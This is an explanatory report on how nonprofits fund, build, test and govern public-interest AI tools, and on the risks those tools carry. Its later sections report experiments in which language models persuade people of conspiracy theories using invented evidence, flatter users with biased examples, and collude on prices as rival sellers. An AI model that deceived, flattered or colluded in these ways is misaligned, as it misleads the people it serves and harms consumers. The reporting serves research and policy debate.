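Computing power is a smaller obstacle for some nonprofits than their budgets might suggest. SecureDNA's prototype and Jacaranda's models were cheap to run. Training a large model or running a service that answers millions of people every day costs far more. Some nonprofits get help from companies. Prime Intellect, for example, helped with computing power for the projects in Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. Such help can end at short notice, so a nonprofit should know what the full price would be and make sure it can move its tool to another supplier.

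Hiring is often harder. Nonprofits cannot match the salaries and shares that AI companies can offer. An organisation that supports nonprofits in poorer countries told Rethink Priorities that some of them cannot find a machine-learning engineer even when they have the money. Nonprofits could share experts. Rethink Priorities thinks incubators or visiting specialists might cut the cost of fine-tuning to $5,000–10,000 per organisation.

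Nonprofits also compete for the same few people. Tessa Alexanian, who had built an open-source screening tool, recently joined Sentinel Bio to run its DNA security programme. She may achieve more there, but in a field of fewer than 50 people her old job may be hard to fill.

A nonprofit can also build something good that few people use. A company would see that revenue was missing, but a nonprofit may continue as long as its donors are satisfied. Every Cure has a category for drugs that work for a disease but doctors seldom prescribe for it. It is setting up a team to work with insurers, patient groups and the people who write treatment guidelines. For AI tools, a funder could ask for a committed first user before paying for more than a prototype. This would exclude some ideas whose users do not yet know what they want, so it suits larger grants better than small ones.

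### Depending on one funder

ARPA-H accounts for up to $124 million of the $184 million in Every Cure's three largest known awards. If the agency changed its priorities, Every Cure might have a long list of promising drugs and too little money to test them. Charitable funders also change their plans. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is closing, partly because its identity was so closely tied to the people who ran it.

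Having several funders reduces this risk, but each may want its own reports and have its own idea of what the nonprofit should do. A single large grant lasting several years gives staff more time to work. A reasonable compromise is to accept the large grant but keep enough money in reserve to find another funder, or to hand the tool over properly if nobody else will pay.

Stable funding can also keep a project running for too long. Monrad and colleagues expect DNA screening to improve, but acknowledge that advances in AI and biotechnology could make it less reliable than they had hoped. They say that if this happened, they would give lower priority to work they have long championed. A funder with several programmes can make such a change more easily than a nonprofit with only one service.

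### When a nonprofit changes its mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. It soon needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. In October 2025 it turned this company into a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint its board.

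Supporters of the change can point out that the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. The original nonprofit could never have raised that much from donors. The foundation can still replace the company's directors if they neglect its mission.

The foundation's wealth now depends on OpenAI's success. A 1% fall in the value of its original stake would cost it $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. That gives the foundation a financial reason not to fund research that might damage the company, such as a public test in which OpenAI's models do badly. The foundation and the company also had nearly the same board members when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would largely have been checking their own decisions. An independent committee that chose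 the foundation's safety grants would reduce this conflict.

Elicit, an AI tool that finds and summarises scientific papers, is a smaller and less troubling example. Ought, a nonprofit research group, developed it with charitable grants as part of an effort to use AI to improve people's reasoning. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation and raised $9 million from investors. It raised another $22 million in 2025. Researchers got a better-funded tool, and donors no longer had to support it.

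But Elicit now has to please customers and investors. Drug companies will pay for faster literature reviews, while few people will pay for help with a difficult moral question. The move was a success if donors mainly wanted a good research assistant, but donors who wanted a tool for questions that no customer would pay to answer may have to fund another one.

A funder can prepare for this by making the grant conditional on the nonprofit publishing its code and data, so that another group can continue the work if the mission changes. It can also ask for free access for certain users, or for a share in any company that results. These terms may put off some investors, so they make most sense for tools that would lose much of their public value if they served only paying customers.

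### Testing tools instead of building them

Ideally, Forethought would like the developers of epistemic tools to have both plenty of money and good incentives. A company that earns money from advertising might design a tool to keep people's attention, and a political group might design one to favour its side. An independent nonprofit has fewer such temptations but often can't afford to build the best tool. As a compromise, Forethought proposes that organisations with good incentives but little money test other people's tools and publish the results.

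Testing AI tools can be much cheaper than building them. Suppose a nonprofit wants to compare ten AI fact-checkers on 2,000 claims. Having two experts judge each claim, at $20 per judgement, costs $80,000. Getting 20,000 answers from the tools at 5 cents each adds $1,000. When a developer releases a new version, the nonprofit can test it for another $100. A nonprofit building its own fact-checker would need many of the same expert judgements, as well as engineers and the money to serve its users.

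Publishing results also gives companies a reason to improve, because buyers can see which fact-checking tool makes the fewest mistakes. Public tests have already had some of this effect in forecasting and protein folding. Forethought also wants outsiders to be able to examine how a tool reaches its answers, so that people who disagree about whether to trust it can look at the evidence.

The nonprofit has to stay independent of the companies whose tools it tests, because a company that pays for the test, or can withdraw access to its tool, might put pressure on the testers. It also needs to keep some of the test claims secret and replace them regularly, since developers may train their tools on the published ones. This takes steady funding, although much less than building a rival tool would.

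Publishing every result from tests of DNA screening would be a mistake. IFP warns that even a public list of the manufacturers that screen would help attackers find the ones that don't. Testers can instead send detailed results to each manufacturer and the government, and publish only overall figures.

Testing also cannot replace building where no tool exists. Every Cure would have had little to evaluate if it had only evaluated other organisations' searches for new uses of generic drugs. A nonprofit with $500,000 can probably do more good by testing AI fact-checking tools, which companies are already improving, than by building another one. For a language that no company serves, the same money would be better spent recording its speakers.

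## Could these tools do harm even when built for the public?

Some people worry that work on public-interest tools speeds up the development of dangerous AI, or that cartels and criminals will use the tools too. Others fear that people will trust tools that mislead them, or that the tools will give more power to whoever controls them.

### Speeding up AI in general

A successful tool can attract investors to AI, and its developers may produce data or methods that improve general-purpose models. Anyone who thinks society needs more time to prepare for advanced AI therefore has some reason to object to almost any such project.

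Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that it depends on how close the tool is to AI research. A negotiation tool could bring in investment through publicity, but it could also draw talented people away from building more powerful models, and they expect the net effect to be very small. An automated researcher could matter more, because methods that automate one field may help automate others. For a tool like that, they would build it only if

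benefit of having the tool sooner > cost of having less time to prepare.

Suppose a tool would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each month of lost preparation would raise it by 0.05 points. The tool is then worth building if it brings advanced AI forward by less than two months. A mediation tool that brings it forward by an hour would be well within that limit, but an automated researcher with the same benefit that brings it forward by three months would not be worth building. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so people who disagree about how much a month of preparation reduces the risk will also disagree about whether to build the tool.

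Coefficient Giving considered this risk before offering its grants for forecasting and reasoning tools. It judged that the grants would probably do more good than harm because the sum was fairly small, the money would fund particular uses of AI rather than better general models, and the work would help models accurately express the information they have learned. It also tried not to encourage projects that could make AI better at deceiving people or acting on its own.

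The argument from size is good for most tools. Anthropic's sale of shares in November raised about 8,000 times as much as the $10 million Coefficient Giving had planned to spend. But a small grant can have a large effect if AI companies want what it produces. Coefficient Giving hoped that public test results would start "a race to the top" among AI developers. In such a race, companies might spend far more on the tested skills than the funder had.

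The concern about harm is strongest for automated safety research, because an agent that can design experiments on deception can probably also design experiments that make models more capable. It also applies to proof checkers, which developers can use to check a model's proofs automatically during training, as was done with Lean for AlphaProof. 80,000 Hours warns that better forecasting might improve AI's ability to plan, which it considers dangerous, and thinks fact-checking tools are much safer. Companies already train AI forecasters and automate their own research, so an outside group would add less to both the danger and the benefit than it would have in 2024.

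### Price-fixing, crime and coups

An AI inspector that could help two governments keep an arms treaty would also help companies fix prices. Cartels are hard to hold together because members can cheat. If three cement companies agree to charge $120 a tonne instead of $100, each can win customers by secretly offering $115. An inspector that read all three companies' invoices and reported only whether anyone had cheated would solve this problem. People plotting a coup have a similar problem, because each needs to know whether enough others will join, and any of them might go to the police.

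80,000 Hours guesses that few people have truly malicious aims, so tools that help people cooperate should usually do more good than harm. But an ordinary wish for profit is enough to motivate price-fixing, and software can sometimes do it without anyone planning it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which simple learning programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), those programs often needed long training and competitors could exploit them, but pricing agents that use language models avoid both problems. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of such agents colluded readily. The agents were rival sellers, so this doesn't show how much a negotiation tool would help a cartel.

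Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* accepts that price-setters, crime rings and coup plotters could use coordination tools, especially confidential ones. It tries to limit the danger mainly by choosing which tools to build and how:

- **Group discussion.** An AI that helps a group reach a decision can keep its records open, so that members can look for attempts to manipulate it.
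- **Rules and charters.** An AI that looks for loopholes in an organisation's rules could help someone seize control of it. Forethought would make this tool widely available so that others can find and close the loopholes.
- **Introductions.** An AI that introduces people with shared interests needs to know what they privately want. Sharing that information widely would help governments and companies spy on people, while keeping it completely secret would help criminals find each other. Forethought suggests filtering who can see what, but isn't sure how best to solve this.
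- **Oversight.** An AI could compare a public body's confidential records with its public claims and report discrepancies to the officials who oversee it.

Forethought also argues that someone will build coordination tools anyway, probably with less care, and that the rest of society could use these tools to organise against people who misuse them. It admits that it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions are safest.

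These limits work best when a careful organisation runs the tool as a service and can refuse customers, and they work poorly for software that anyone can copy and change. The confidential inspector is the hardest case because its usefulness for a treaty depends on secrecy. Its operator could refuse to answer questions about prices. It could also keep records that a court could open, but few governments would accept that for their weapons secrets.

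Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. Suppose criminals steal a hospital's records and threaten to publish them unless it pays. Publishing them would cost the hospital $10 million, but would gain the criminals nothing and increase their risk of arrest. The hospital can refuse to pay, because the criminals would then be better off not publishing. But if they can prove that software will publish the records automatically unless it receives a payment, the hospital has a reason to pay up to $10 million.

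In Forethought's sketch of an AI arbitration service, penalties can take effect automatically, but either side can appeal to human auditors and eventually to the courts. That makes the service much less useful for extortion, since no court would enforce the criminals' terms. The hospital could also bind itself never to pay, but this protects it only if the criminals know before they commit themselves.

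### Trust a tool has not earned

Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could keep the trust it won early, because people may ask it which tools to trust and it may recommend itself.

The chatbot Grok won users' trust before anyone had good evidence of its accuracy, though users can still switch easily. Users of X adopted it as a fact-checker although that was not its main purpose, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.7 million English-language requests on X for Grok or its competitor Perplexity to check a fact between February and September 2025. When the two chatbots rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

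A tool can also be wrong in ways nobody can detect, for instance because its developers trained it on answers that people merely found convincing. Forethought gives the example of advice on whether AI systems are conscious. If the advice were wrong, society could mistreat beings that suffer or give enormous power to machines that feel nothing, and no later event would reveal the mistake.

### Does AI advice make beliefs more accurate?

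The effect depends heavily on the AI's instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the table shows how far people's belief moved on a 100-point scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
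|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was not instructed to be accurate, it was about as effective at misleading people as at informing them. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI also rose more after it argued for the conspiracy theory than after it argued against it. After a later conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

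A fourth experiment tested newer models. When told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in it substantially. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore make a model much harder to misuse in this way, but three of the four had not done so.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why these conversations reduce belief in conspiracies by changing one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans. The AI still worked when it gave shorter answers, when participants knew it wanted to change their minds, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or evidence. This suggests that public fact-checkers can be open about their purpose and still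 be effective. But people can't easily tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning beforehand gives some protection, at least in politics.

An AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. All three numbers had to be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants told an AI their guess, and it gave them more examples. Of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers.

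The mathematics shows that even a perfectly rational person could fall into this trap. If the AI picks examples that fit the person's guess, and the person takes them for a fair sample, then on average

belief in a rule after the example = belief in it before.

A group of such people gets no closer to the truth, yet each becomes more confident in their first guess. In the experiment, ordinary GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to flatter them.

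A broader experiment had more reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 tasks, covering investing, giving to others, public policy and other matters. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the option a person already favoured than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no AI, and accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the AI to push people further apart. Participants may have discounted the flattery and kept the information, which was harder in the number game because the examples themselves were biased.

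It is unclear whether competition will make flattery worse. Batista and Griffiths cite studies in which people preferred agreeable models, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery.

AI fact-checks have given mixed results. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly help people tell true from false. They also made people doubt true headlines that the model had wrongly labelled false. *@Grok Is This True?*, a newer experiment with 1,592 Americans, found that AI fact-checks affected accuracy about as much as professional ones did. But when people knew a verdict came from Grok, their reaction depended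 on their politics.

Relying on AI may also weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average. In the fourth week, their accuracy on new items they judged alone after each session was 15.3% lower than at the start. But their unaided accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so the evidence of lasting harm is weak.

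AI advice tends to make beliefs somewhat more accurate when the model is meant to inform and the question has a known answer. These experiments provide little evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Unequal access and political control

People may not know that their AI tool is weaker than someone else's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four simulated markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across the four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Half of all items cost $12 or less. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This was a small test with volunteers, but it suggests that customers with a worse negotiator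 may not complain or switch.

Large companies and governments could gain a lot from having better negotiation or forecasting tools than others. Forethought expects expensive negotiation tools to help wealthy users first, and fears that a group with better forecasts could use them to gain money or political power and so stay ahead.

Public funding does not remove the problem of control, because the funder can favour its own views and a change of government can end a project. In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled scores of research grants on misinformation. Myers (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* that one was for a tool to detect AI-faked photos and videos. The National Science Foundation also ended a $5 million grant to a Wisconsin professor who studied and promoted accurate claims about vaccines. According to PBS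 Wisconsin, the agency said it would not support work against misinformation that could be used to infringe protected speech. HigherGov lists the project, Course Correct, as running from September 2022 to April 18, 2025. People who distrust official fact-checking may welcome the cancellations, while others may see political interference.

Open access is the most direct answer to unequal access, but it is expensive when each use takes a lot of computing. If an AI negotiator reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 in each dispute, it costs $12 per dispute at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so a free service for a million disputes a year would cost $12 million. Free access also lets in cartels and extortionists unless the operator checks who its users are, and those checks add to the cost and deter some honest users.

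Independent audits can catch a biased tool, but auditors need to see its instructions as well as the model. The same GPT-4o informed or misled people depending on its instructions, which an operator can change overnight. Besides checking each claim, auditors need to test what people believe after using the tool. Even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in conspiracies, because the AI selected true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. Such tests can be fairly cheap. Batista and Griffiths paid their participants about $600 in total, though auditors would also need staff and would have to repeat the test after each major change.

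Competing providers make it harder for one company or ministry to decide what everyone hears. Variety among AI systems can also make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language-model agent could not sustain high prices with an older kind of learning program, which could not interpret the agent's signals. But competing providers each have to pay for much of the same work, and if they all rent the same general model, they may share its mistakes. People can choose the fact-checker that suits their politics. On X, requests to Grok came disproportionately from Republicans and requests to Perplexity from Democrats.

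### Companies, states and nonprofits as builders

Companies are the builders most likely to speed up AI in general, because they can use what they learn in their other products. They also profit from users' trust in a tool, whether or not the tool deserves it. Coefficient Giving expects companies to fix glaring factual errors but to leave subtle biases that don't hurt sales. The risk of lawsuits gives companies some reason to turn away cartels, but they also have a reason to sell their best AI negotiator to whoever pays most.

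A state can prosecute people who misuse a tool and can give every citizen access to it. Misuse by the state itself is the greater danger, because the state has police, confidential records and the power to make people use its system. A parliament could use an oversight tool that reads officials' files to find corruption, but a president could also use it to find disloyal staff. The tool's auditors should therefore answer to a court or parliament rather than to the ministry that runs it.

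A nonprofit has no such powers, though its donors may want to influence the tool's output. If it publishes its code, outsiders can look for bias, but AI companies can also adopt its methods and criminals can remove its safeguards. A nonprofit may do best with fact-checking, where openness helps most and a copy would be of little use to criminals. Few small charities could afford to run a confidential negotiation service, because it would need staff to screen users and defend its servers for as long as it ran.
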